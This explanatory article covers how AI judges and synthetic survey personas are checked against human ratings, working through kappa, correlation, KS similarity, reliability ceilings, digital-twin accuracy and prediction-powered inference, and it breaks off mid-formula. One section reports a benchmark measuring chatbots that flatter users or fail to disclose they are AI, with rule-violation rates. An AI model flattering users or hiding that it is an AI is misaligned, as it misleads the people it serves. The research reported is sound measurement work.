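# Checking AI Judges and Synthetic Personas Against Human Ratings

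## How a model's ratings are compared with people's

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do two kinds of work that researchers used to pay people for. A model used as an AI judge rates or compares text, most often written by other AI systems, in place of a human rater. A model used as a synthetic persona fills in questionnaires as a described person, real or invented. If the description consists of one real person's own earlier answers, the persona is called that person's digital twin. Both uses are far cheaper than asking people, but they need some reason to think that the model's answers resemble the ones people would have given. The usual reason is a number that measures how closely the model's answers matched people's on a sample where both are available.

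*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compares 4,501 human ratings of AI-written workplace text with the scores that 33 AI judge set-ups, differing in model and prompt, gave to the same kind of responses. The human ratings came from a survey of American workers, who rated responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. The scale ran from 1 (needs complete rework) through 7 (just good enough to use without edits) to 9 (superior).

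In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic personas with people using 57 market research surveys. In these surveys, a total of 9,300 Americans saw an idea for a personal care product and rated how likely they were to buy it from 1 to 5. For each respondent, the researchers gave a model some of that person's characteristics, such as age, gender and income, showed it the same product idea and asked how likely it was to buy the product.

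In both cases, people and the model receive the same items, and someone compares their answers. The people's answers are the human reference data, the group who gave them is the rater panel, and a similarity score is any number that measures how close the two sets of answers are.

### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration here means checking a model's ratings against human reference data, then adjusting the ratings, or the estimates made from them, to fit. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) reports that some judge models rated the same conversations higher than others did, and that one, Qwen2.5, consistently scored too low. To correct for this, the researchers use an anchor set, a limited number of conversations scored by both people and the judge. They use this set to fit a transformation from the judge's scale to the human scale, then apply it to the judge's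 scores for conversations that no person has rated. Another approach leaves the individual ratings unchanged and corrects the final estimate. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, use "statistical calibration" for methods that do this by combining a human sample with a larger sample of model answers.

Forecasters use the word "calibrated" more narrowly. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applies this test to AI judges. For each comparison of two answers, the researchers estimated the probability that the judge's choice would match the human choice. They sorted the comparisons into ten equal groups by that probability and counted how often the choices matched in each group. The average gap between the estimated probability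 and the actual match rate, known as the expected calibration error, was between 0.027 and 0.058 for seven of eight judges. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies the same measure, among others, to the confidence of 14 models.

A judge can be well calibrated and still be a poor substitute for people. For example, a judge that matches the human choice 55% of the time and gives every verdict a 55% probability is perfectly calibrated, even though its verdicts are little better than coin tosses.

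### The similarity scores

The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of items that the model and people label the same way. Suppose people flag 10 of 100 outputs as harmful and an AI judge flags none. They agree on the other 90, so agreement is 90%, even though the judge missed every output that people flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that would arise by chance:

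κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement. C is the agreement expected if people and the judge kept their overall flagging rates but assigned flags at random. In the example, people say "harmless" 90% of the time and the judge says it 100% of the time, so C = 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0. If the judge instead flags ten outputs, five of which people also flagged, agreement is still 90%, but C falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa rises to 0.44.

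When almost every item deserves the same label, chance agreement is so high that a handful of disagreements can push kappa close to zero. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels, but their kappa was 0.067 because nearly all the labels were "correct". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, citing a paradox that Cicchetti and Feinstein described in 1990, and uses alternatives such as PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa. With two labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at one half whatever the data, so it equals 2A − 1, where A is the raw agreement. This gives the experts 0.85, but it also gives 0.80 to the judge that flagged nothing. Whether kappa or PABAK misleads more depends on whether the rare label is the one that matters, as it usually is in safety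 work.

Kappa in its basic form also treats a 9 against an 8 as just as much of a disagreement as a 9 against a 1. For numerical ratings researchers therefore tend to report Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the human rating of an item, y is the model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. r is 1 when the ratings lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Because the formula uses only distances from each average, r does not change if the model rates everything four points lower or squeezes all its ratings into half the scale.

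Lyu and Thompson give an example of what correlation leaves out. A worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if a summary needs at least a 7 to be usable, the worker accepts three of the five and the judge accepts none. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer the intraclass correlation for this reason. The version they use counts a consistent gap between raters as disagreement, and it comes to about 0.24 for these five summaries. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) starts with Pearson correlation and then uses kappa, because ratings can be linearly related without agreeing.

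Surveys often call for a different comparison. A company may not care which respondent gave which answer so long as the overall spread of answers comes out right. Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) similarity measures that:

KS similarity = 1 − max |F(r) − G(r)|

F(r) is the share of people who answered r or lower, G(r) is the same share for the model, and the maximum is taken over all points on the scale. Suppose 20% of people answer 3 or lower on a five-point scale, while every persona answers exactly 3. The shares at 3 are then 20% and 100%, a gap of 0.80. If no other gap is larger, the similarity is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. Maier and colleagues concede that the measure is technically unsuited to answers that have an order but no real distances between them. They use it because it is easy to read and takes the order into account.

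KS similarity compares the overall spread of answers and ignores who gave each one. If half the people answer 1 and half answer 5, a set of personas that gives every person the opposite answer gets a perfect score. KS similarity also doesn't show whether the personas can tell one product from another. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-4o personas for a number directly, the personas nearly always said 3, and KS similarity was only 0.26. But the occasional 2s and 4s fell on the right products, so the correlation with people's average rating of each product reached about 80% of the correlation between two halves of the human sample. When the researchers left the demographic details out of the prompts for another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, KS similarity was 0.91, but the correlation with people's ratings dropped to 50% of the correlation between the two human halves.

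For digital twins there is a real person to compare each answer with. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use individual accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − MAD / range

MAD (mean absolute deviation) is the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, and the range is the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

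That sounds better than it is, partly because even random answers score well above zero. Take three people who answer 3, 4 and 5 on the same scale, and three twins who all answer 4. The average distance is two thirds of a point and accuracy is 0.89, even though the twins' answers give no information about how the three people differ. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) therefore reports accuracy along with the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, and the ratio of the twins' standard deviation to the people's, which shows whether the twins are too similar to one another.

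### Levels of comparison

Similarity can also be measured at different levels. For a single item, researchers check whether the judge's verdict on an answer matches a person's. For a single person, they check whether the twin answered as that respondent did. They can also compare group averages, such as the mean purchase intent for a shampoo, or the order in which people and a judge rank competing systems.

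A judge that usually agrees with people on individual comparisons can still rank systems differently from them, and a judge that agrees less often can rank them the same way. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and a judge matches the human choice only 60% of the time, with the same error rate whichever system people prefer. The judge will pick A in about 54 comparisons (42 of the 70, plus 12 of the other 30), so it still ranks A first. Now suppose people prefer A in 52 of 100 comparisons, and another judge matches them on 90, but all ten of its errors go against A. That judge picks A 42 times and ranks B first. Averaging over comparisons cancels errors only when they go in different directions.

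Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used the same data to measure agreement on single battles and on overall rankings. The data were 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user puts one request to two anonymous AI systems and votes for the better response. Five AI judges also chose the better response in each battle. On single battles, kappa between judge and voter was low for all five judges, from 0.05 to 0.30. Han and Kim then ranked the nine systems by the users' votes and by each judge's verdicts, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across the judges.

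Two judges with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30 ranked the systems almost as people did. Others with kappas of about 0.2 reached a tau of 0.67. Researchers had often remarked that judges can disagree with people on many items and still rank systems well, and Han and Kim had preregistered a prediction that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. The exact figures deserve some caution, because nine systems make for a coarse ranking and a single user's vote is a noisy standard that lowers kappa, but these limitations don't easily explain the spread between judges.

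*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows how averaging can raise the correlation between human and AI scores. Human raters and AI judges scored 300 text samples for traits of the models that wrote them. On single samples, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the scores for each of the 25 models raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78.

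But a judge that orders responses well can still get their absolute levels wrong. In Lyu and Thompson's data, 25 of the 33 judge set-ups ordered at least 60% of response pairs as the workers had, counting ties as half. Their estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with the workers' 61.1%.

The correlation between digital twins and humans can also be misread, because the phrase has two meanings. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and correlate across people, which tests whether people who give higher answers have twins who do too. Other researchers take one person at a time and correlate across questions. This second figure tends to be larger because nearly everyone agrees strongly with some statements and rejects others, so a generic persona with no personal information can reproduce that pattern and correlate well with almost anybody.

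### Reliability and the correlation ceiling

So far the human ratings have served as a fixed target, but people are inconsistent. A rater who gives an essay a 6 today may give it a 7 next week, and a colleague may give it a 5. Reliability is the extent to which ratings repeat when the same people, or others like them, rate again. The standard model splits each observed rating Y into a true value T and noise E that averages out to zero. T is the average that an endless supply of similar raters would arrive at. Then

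reliability = Var(T) / Var(Y)

where Var is the variance across items. A reliability of 1 means that all the differences between ratings reflect differences between items. At 0 they are all noise.

Averaging several raters helps, because it leaves the variance of T as it was and divides the variance of the noise by the number of raters. The Spearman-Brown formula expresses the gain. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

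R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If each rater has a reliability of 0.31, the average of four raters' ratings has a reliability of about 0.64, and the average of sixteen has a reliability of 0.88. These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent.

Noise in the human ratings limits how well any model can correlate with them. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, works out the limit by imagining a perfect predictor, one that outputs T for every item. The noise averages to zero on each item, so it has no correlation with T, and the covariance of T with Y = T + E is just Var(T). Putting that into the definition of correlation gives

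corr(T, Y) = Var(T) / √[Var(T) · Var(Y)] = √[Var(T) / Var(Y)] = √reliability

This limit is called the correlation ceiling, and it is 0.80 when the ratings' reliability is 0.64. A judge that correlates 0.72 with such ratings has reached 90% of the ceiling, which is a good result even though 0.72 may look mediocre. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) reaches the same limit for tests of audio and video quality. Its formula includes the number of votes per item, so researchers can calculate how far extra votes would raise the ceiling. Lyu and Thompson estimate a reliability of only 0.093 for occupation averages, which would cap the correlation at about 0.30.

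The ceiling is easy to confuse with the test-retest benchmark, which is the similarity between two rounds or two samples of human answers. If two similar panels rate the same items, they share only T and their noise is independent, so their correlation is Var(T) / Var(Y). This is the reliability, whereas the ceiling is its square root. Cumlin checked the formula by splitting the raters in each of four datasets of speech, film and music ratings into halves. The predicted correlation was close to the observed one in three datasets (0.798 against 0.801 for one speech dataset) and somewhat low in the fourth (0.258 against 0.297).

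If human ratings have a reliability of 0.64, a second human panel correlates 0.64 with the original one, while a perfect predictor correlates 0.80. A model can therefore correlate better with the original panel than a second panel does. Maier and colleagues divide their personas' correlation by the correlation between two halves of the human sample, which they call the theoretical maximum. By Cumlin's algebra, the correlation between the halves is the square of the maximum. A perfect set of personas could therefore score above 100% on their measure, and a score of 90% is further from perfect than it sounds.

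A model can also be compared with a single human rater. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of scoring spoken English, the average of 80 raters was so stable that the ceiling was 0.99, but a single trained rater correlated only about 0.6 with that average. A model that scores above 0.6 in that study matches the average better than a typical individual rater does, but may still be far from matching it as closely as the ceiling allows.

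High reliability does not show that a panel's ratings are valid, meaning that they measure what people take them to measure. A habit that all the panel's members share, such as a liking for longer answers, repeats from one round to the next and therefore counts as part of T. Two reliable panels can also disagree. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), for example, one judge's scores for the same 1,600 summaries correlate at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

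### Mirroring

A model that reaches the ceiling against a sound panel has reproduced the pattern of human answers on the items in the check, which is mirroring. Two stronger claims often accompany this one: that the model's answers arise in the same way as people's, and that the match will hold for new items. Each needs its own evidence.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for a model producing the same answers as people through a different process. People who use an anxiety questionnaire assume that something like the appraisal of threats produces the answers. A language model can produce the same answers from patterns in text and get an identical score. This is harmless for some purposes. For example, a firm choosing between two shampoos needs the right answer but doesn't need to care how it was produced.

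Whether the match holds on new items is a more practical worry, because nobody needs a model for questions that people have already answered. Hullman and colleagues report that researchers commonly show a match between model and human answers on one set of studies, then treat the two as interchangeable in related studies. If the model's training data included the published studies, the match may come partly from memorization, in which case it will overstate how well the model matches people on new items.

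An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between people's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios and those of GPT-3.5. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in 30 of these scenarios to shift their meaning, then asked people and several models to rate both versions. In one scenario, a man cut off an elder's beard to shame him; in the new version, he did it to shave him. People's average rating moved from −2.94, clearly wrong, to 0.48, about neutral. The average for GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, moved from −3.90 to −3.82. In another scenario, somebody closed a lift door on an elderly neighbour, who became an elderly mosquito in the new version. People's average moved from −2.36 to 1.22, and the model's from −3.47 to −3.28.

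## The case for letting models stand in for human raters

Failures like the one with the elderly mosquito suggest that a model's agreement with people won't carry over to every new item. But people who defend AI judges and synthetic personas usually make a much weaker claim, which starts from the fact that human raters disagree with one another too. A company that pays three people to rate the same chatbot answers doesn't expect identical ratings. If one of them leaves, the company is satisfied with a replacement who agrees with the other two about as often as they agree with each other.

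The argument is that a model that meets the same standard as human raters can fill a vacancy on the panel. Adding the model changes the ratings no more than adding another person would, and employers routinely accept such changes. How the model arrives at its ratings doesn't matter, because employers rarely ask human raters how they arrive at theirs. The model can also rate thousands of answers that nobody would have paid a person to read. The argument assumes that the human raters are a fair standard and that the items in the check resemble those the model will later rate.

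### AI judges

The best-known early evidence comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, had six chatbots answer them, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same pairs twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed. Leaving ties out, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time on the first part of the questions, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and random verdicts would have given 33%.

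Zheng and colleagues had a reason to expect models to agree well with human raters. Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between answers, so these models have learned a good deal about what people prefer.

It may seem odd that a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that in every comparison there is one answer that most people would prefer, and that each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it:

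agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 81% corresponds to a p of about 0.89, so a judge that always picked the majority's answer would agree with a randomly chosen rater about 89% of the time. On the same assumptions, GPT-4's 85% means that it picked the majority's answer about 94% of the time, compared with about 89% for a single human rater. These figures are rough, because some comparisons are harder than others and the two agreement rates come from different sets of votes. But they illustrate the strongest form of the argument, which is that a model may be a better rater than the person it replaces.

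Some of GPT-4's disagreements with human raters may not have been errors. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4's judgments may have included points the raters had missed, or they may only have been persuasive.

The agreement rate also varied with the pair of chatbots, from 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, a small model with no training as an assistant, so many of the comparisons were easy. Agreement of 85% on this mixture is therefore weak evidence of how the judge would do with two versions of the same product. GPT-4 also had trouble with mathematics, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with ten maths questions. The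 number fell to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately first and then gave it that solution as a reference.

Later researchers turned the comparison of two percentages into a formal test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn, measuring how well each matches the remaining annotators. The model can do slightly worse than the annotator and still win, as long as a significance test shows that the gap is smaller than a set margin, which reflects the money and labour the model saves. If the model wins against at least half of the annotators, the test counts the replacement as justified.

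That procedure needs a panel whose members have labelled the same items, which many projects don't have. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops this requirement by measuring agreement across the whole panel. It tests whether a panel of people and a model agree among themselves at least nearly as well as a panel made up only of people, and about 100 labelled items are often enough. The paper acknowledges that if the people hardly agree with each other, a model can pass even though nobody's labels contain a useful signal, and that the test can't detect mistakes that the model and the people share.

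*Judge's Verdict*, published in October 2025 by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, tested 54 models in two steps. Three trained annotators and the models scored the same 1,994 answers to questions, most of them from chatbots that had been given documents to consult. They compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass the first step, a model's scores had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the average of the three annotators' scores, and 36 models passed.

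The second step uses kappa. The researchers calculate the model's kappa with each of the three annotators, take the average, and compare it with the kappas among the annotators themselves:

z = (κ of the model − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of the three human–human kappas and σ is their standard deviation. A model counts as "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and 23 models qualified. Another four, which the paper calls "super-consistent", had a z above 1, meaning they agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The remaining nine, including GPT-4, the judge that started the discussion in 2023, agreed with people too little to count as human-like.

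"Human-like" is a weaker description than it sounds, because the width of the passing band depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. If one pair had agreed much less than the other two, the band would have been wider and more models could have passed. The published scores also don't quite fit the formula. Qwen2.5-72B has a z slightly above zero, even though its kappa of 0.785 is below the human–human average of 0.801. The paper mentions that the human average in this step varies with the model in the group, which may explain the difference. Against the fixed figure of 0.801, only five of the 54 models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

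Still, 0.801 is a demanding standard, because the annotators had reference answers and had to reach 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot before the real work began. A model that comes close to their level of agreement on such a task has done something useful. The results of the four "super-consistent" models are harder to interpret. *Judge's Verdict* suggests that these models may find the right score more reliably than any one person, or that they may smooth over cases where people have good reasons to disagree. Either would raise kappa, so kappa can't show which explanation is correct.

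Researchers still validate the judges behind new benchmarks by comparing how often the judge agrees with people and how often people agree with each other. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 chatbots for behaviour that could encourage unhealthy attachment, such as flattering users or failing to tell them that they are talking to an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each reply broke a given rule. Six members of the research group then labelled 90 replies, with two people on each. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

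With only 90 replies, the figure for agreement between people has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate shortfall in the judge's performance. A second study used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge agreed with people 82.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% between people. On whether a chatbot had invented a personal life for itself, the judge did as well as a person (97.5% against 95%). On flattery it reached only 70%, against 90% between people. Twenty replies per rule is a small sample, but the 20-point gap suggests that a judge can pass overall and still be a poor substitute for people on a particular rule.

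Huang and colleagues had two other models judge the same replies. The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between any two judges, but the violation rates varied by judge. Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.5% of the rules according to Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. The case for replacing human raters is therefore much stronger for ranking chatbots than for estimating their violation rates.

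### Semantic similarity rating

The matching claim for synthetic personas is that a panel of them resembles a human panel about as closely as a second human panel would. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3 was given the backgrounds of real American survey respondents, and its answers correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94. But models often give unnatural answers when they have to pick a number, as in the market research surveys where GPT-4o personas nearly always chose 3 out of 5.

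Maier and colleagues argue that the problem is asking for a number. Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, lets the persona answer in words and then converts the answer into a rating. They asked each persona how likely it was to buy a product and collected two short free-text replies. A persona might say, for example, that it would probably buy the product because it looked easy to use.

They then used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. They did the same for five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, running from a statement that a purchase is unlikely to one that it is likely. Cosine similarity measures how closely the reply's vector v points in the same direction as an anchor's vector a:

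γ = (v · a) / (|v| |a|)

This gives five similarities, one for each rating. To turn them into probabilities, the method subtracts the lowest of the five from each and divides by the total:

p(r) = (γ(r) − γ_min) / Σ(γ(k) − γ_min)

Here r is the rating, and the sum runs over all five ratings k. Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.52, 0.56, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.66. Subtracting 0.52 leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.14, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each by 0.46 gives 0% for a rating of 1, 9% for 2, 22% for 3, 39% for 4 and 30% for 5, for an average rating of 3.9. Without the subtraction, all five ratings would get between 17% and 23%, because even statements with opposite meanings are fairly close together when both are about buying something. The researchers repeated the calculation with six sets of anchors and averaged the results. Averaging over all the personas in a survey then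 gives the distribution of ratings for that product.

They compared this method with direct rating, where the persona picks a number, and follow-up rating, where the persona replies in words and a second copy of the model turns the reply into a number. They scored each method by KS similarity and by what they call correlation attainment. This is the correlation between the personas and people, divided by the correlation between two halves of the human sample.

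| Method | GPT-4o, KS similarity | GPT-4o, correlation attainment | Gemini 2.0 Flash, KS similarity | Gemini 2.0 Flash, correlation attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | 82% | 0.39 | 80% |
| Follow-up rating | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 92% |
| Semantic similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | 91% |

The new method clearly improves the spread of answers. Its advantage in ordering products is smaller, and with Gemini the follow-up rating was slightly better at this. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional statistical model on half of the surveys, using respondents' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. Its attainment on the other half was 65%, against 88% for GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating. The personas had no survey answers to draw on, so the product descriptions must have provided useful information.

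However, part of the improvement in KS similarity comes from the method itself. Each reply counts partly towards several ratings, so a survey would show a natural-looking spread even if all the personas wrote the same sentence. In the worked example, a panel of identical personas would still produce some 2s, some 3s and plenty of 4s and 5s.

KS similarity can be misleading. When Gemini's prompts contained no demographic details, KS similarity rose while attainment fell to 50%. That 50% came from the best of the six anchor sets; with all six averaged, as in the table, attainment was 15.5%. The personas had become positive about every product. This hardly hurt KS similarity because people had been positive about nearly every product too. Their average ratings across the 57 products clustered tightly around 4.0, so one favourable distribution fitted almost every survey.

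A company that looked only at KS similarity would therefore have picked the version without personal details, which was nearly useless for choosing between products. If it had looked only at correlation attainment, it might have settled for direct rating, where personas mostly answered 3 while most people answered 4 or 5. Direct rating would be good enough for ranking ideas, but a sales forecast based on it would be far too low.

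The anchor statements are another reason for caution. Maier and colleagues adjusted them by hand on the same 57 surveys and say they don't know how well the anchors would work on others. When they wrote new anchors for a question about how relevant the product was, semantic similarity rating reached 82% attainment and follow-up rating reached 91%. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that the anchors mattered more than anything else it varied. The method gave the intended rating 29 percentage points more often with everyday wording than with formal wording. On 69 test replies, it gave the exact rating 65% to 77% of the time, compared with 83% to 87% for models that read the reply and chose a number. But the models' ratings had only about a quarter of the variance, so they made the answers look more uniform than they were.

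### What "90% of test–retest reliability" means

Maier and colleagues summarise their main result as 90% of human test–retest reliability. Their benchmark is the correlation between two random halves of the respondents, averaged over 2,000 splits; they didn't survey anyone twice. For GPT-4o, the correlation between personas and people was 0.724, or 90.2% of the benchmark, so the benchmark must have been about 0.80.

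The correlation ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.90, and a correlation that high would be an attainment of 112%. How close the personas could have come to that figure depends on how noisy their own averages were. For each split, the researchers drew a random sample of personas the same size as the human half, which adds some chance variation to the synthetic side. If this variation obscured the differences between products as much as it does in human samples, even an ideal set of personas would score only 100%, and the paper's reading would be right.

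Noise probably affected the personas' ratings much less than people's. Each persona's rating is an average of two replies, and each reply is itself an average over the scale instead of a single choice. The personas' average ratings also differed more from product to product than people's did, so a little noise would change their order less. The true maximum therefore lies between 100% and 112%, probably nearer 112%.

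At 112%, the personas reached about 81% of the highest possible correlation, not 90%. Squaring 0.81 gives 0.65, so they captured roughly two thirds of the variance in how much people actually liked the products. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a human panel of about 40 people would have done equally well, whereas these surveys averaged 163 respondents. The personas are still useful for sorting through a long list of ideas at almost no cost. Maier and colleagues recommend a similar use, screening ideas with personas and keeping human panels for the most promising ones.

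All the authors work either for PyMC Labs, which developed the method, or for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products and would save money if the method worked. They report the results that weaken their case, including the experiment without demographic details. But because they tuned the anchors, it is especially important to test the method on somebody else's surveys.

### Early results for digital twins

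The human benchmark for a digital twin is how consistently the person it models answers the same survey twice. Proponents argue that nobody can expect a twin to predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do, so its accuracy should be judged as a share of that consistency.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made this approach well known with *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and views. The researchers then gave each transcript to a model and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. In the first version of the study, the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside*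 (2026) points out that this figure is a ratio, not the share of answers the model got right. Personas based only on demographics scored about 70% on the same measure.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a similar figure from questionnaires in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over several weeks, built twins from most of the answers, and tested the twins on 88 questions they had held back. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%. When people answered the same questions again, their accuracy was 81.7%, so the twins reached 88% of the human benchmark.

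Ratios of 85% and 88% are less impressive than they sound, because even very poor predictions get a high ratio. Random guesses were 59.2% accurate on the questions Toubia and colleagues used, which is 72% of the human benchmark. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and people's own consistency scores 100%, the twins score 56%.

Park and colleagues revised their interview study in November 2026, now using Claude Opus 5.5, and the new version allows a stricter comparison. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Twins based on interviews matched 69.4% of their answers, and twins based on both interviews and surveys matched 72.8%, or 92% of the human benchmark. But giving everybody the sample's most common answer matched 59.3%, or 75% of the benchmark, without using any information about the individual. Personas based on demographics matched only slightly more,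 at 60.4%. Interviews closed half of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, and interviews and surveys together closed two thirds of it. Knowing the person therefore produces a real gain, but readers couldn't work out its size from the original 85% figure.

A twin could score above the benchmark, for the same reason that GPT-4 could agree with people more than they agreed with each other. A person's second set of answers varies partly by chance, and a twin that always gave the person's most typical answer would avoid that variation.

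Success on attitude questions also didn't always extend to other tasks. In games played for real money, none of the prompted twins in the revised study predicted people's choices better than the sample's average choice did. Toubia and colleagues' twins reproduced only about half of the classic experimental effects seen in their human participants. In one experiment, people see an arbitrary number before guessing how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and the number pulls their guesses toward it. About 10% of the participants knew the answer, compared with 98.8% of their twins, so the twins made few guesses for the number to influence. In another, about 45% of participants refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk, compared with only 4% of the twins.

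These gaps between individual accuracy and group results led to a larger test of twins across 19 studies. Park and colleagues have also become more careful. Three of them have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, but the revised paper says that its findings don't establish that simulated answers can, or should, replace human ones.

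## The case for correcting model ratings with a human sample

Another group of researchers, many of them statisticians, treats an AI judge or a set of synthetic personas as a cheap instrument that probably reads too high or too low, rather than asking whether it rates well enough to replace people. A kitchen scale that adds 30 grams to everything is still useful if somebody also weighs a few items on an accurate scale, works out the error and subtracts it. On this view, researchers can use as many model ratings as they like once people have rated some of the same items, but they shouldn't report the model's ratings on their own.

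Correcting model ratings with a human sample addresses a problem that agreement tests leave unsolved. Huang and colleagues' judges ranked chatbots almost identically but gave quite different violation rates. Anyone publishing such a rate needs to know which judge is closer to what people would have found, and a fairly small number of human ratings can show this.

A model can be less accurate when its ratings are corrected with human ratings than when they replace them. Even a poor judge is acceptable, because the human ratings reveal its bias. But people have to supply ratings for every new result instead of checking the judge once, and those ratings have to come from the right people and cover the right items.

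### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method of this kind comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It works with predictions from any machine-learning system, and they demonstrated it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology. For an average, it amounts to a formula that survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator:

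corrected estimate = (model's average over all items) + (average of human rating minus model rating, on the items both rated)

Suppose an AI judge reads 10,000 answers from a chatbot and passes 80% of them. People rate 200 of these answers, picked at random, and pass 70%. The judge passes 78% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 8 points higher than the human rate, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 80 − 8 = 72%.

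The 70% that people passed should be adjusted rather than simply reported, because the judge's ratings help show whether the 200 answers were typical. The judge passed 78% of the 200 and 80% of all the answers, which suggests that the 200 were slightly worse than the rest. If people respond to the difference as the judge does, they would have passed about two points more of the full set, which again gives 72%.

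The estimate is unbiased, meaning that if somebody drew many random samples of 200 and repeated the calculation, the results would average out to the share of answers that people would pass. Because every answer has the same chance of being sampled, the judge's pass rate on the sample is on average the same as its pass rate on all 10,000, so the two judge figures cancel out on average. That leaves the human pass rate on the sample, which on average equals the human pass rate for the whole set. This holds however accurate the judge is. Even a judge that tossed coins would give an unbiased estimate, though a less precise one.

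Any single sample can still be off by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the estimate:

estimate ± 1.96 · √(variance of the human–model differences / n + variance of the model's ratings / N)

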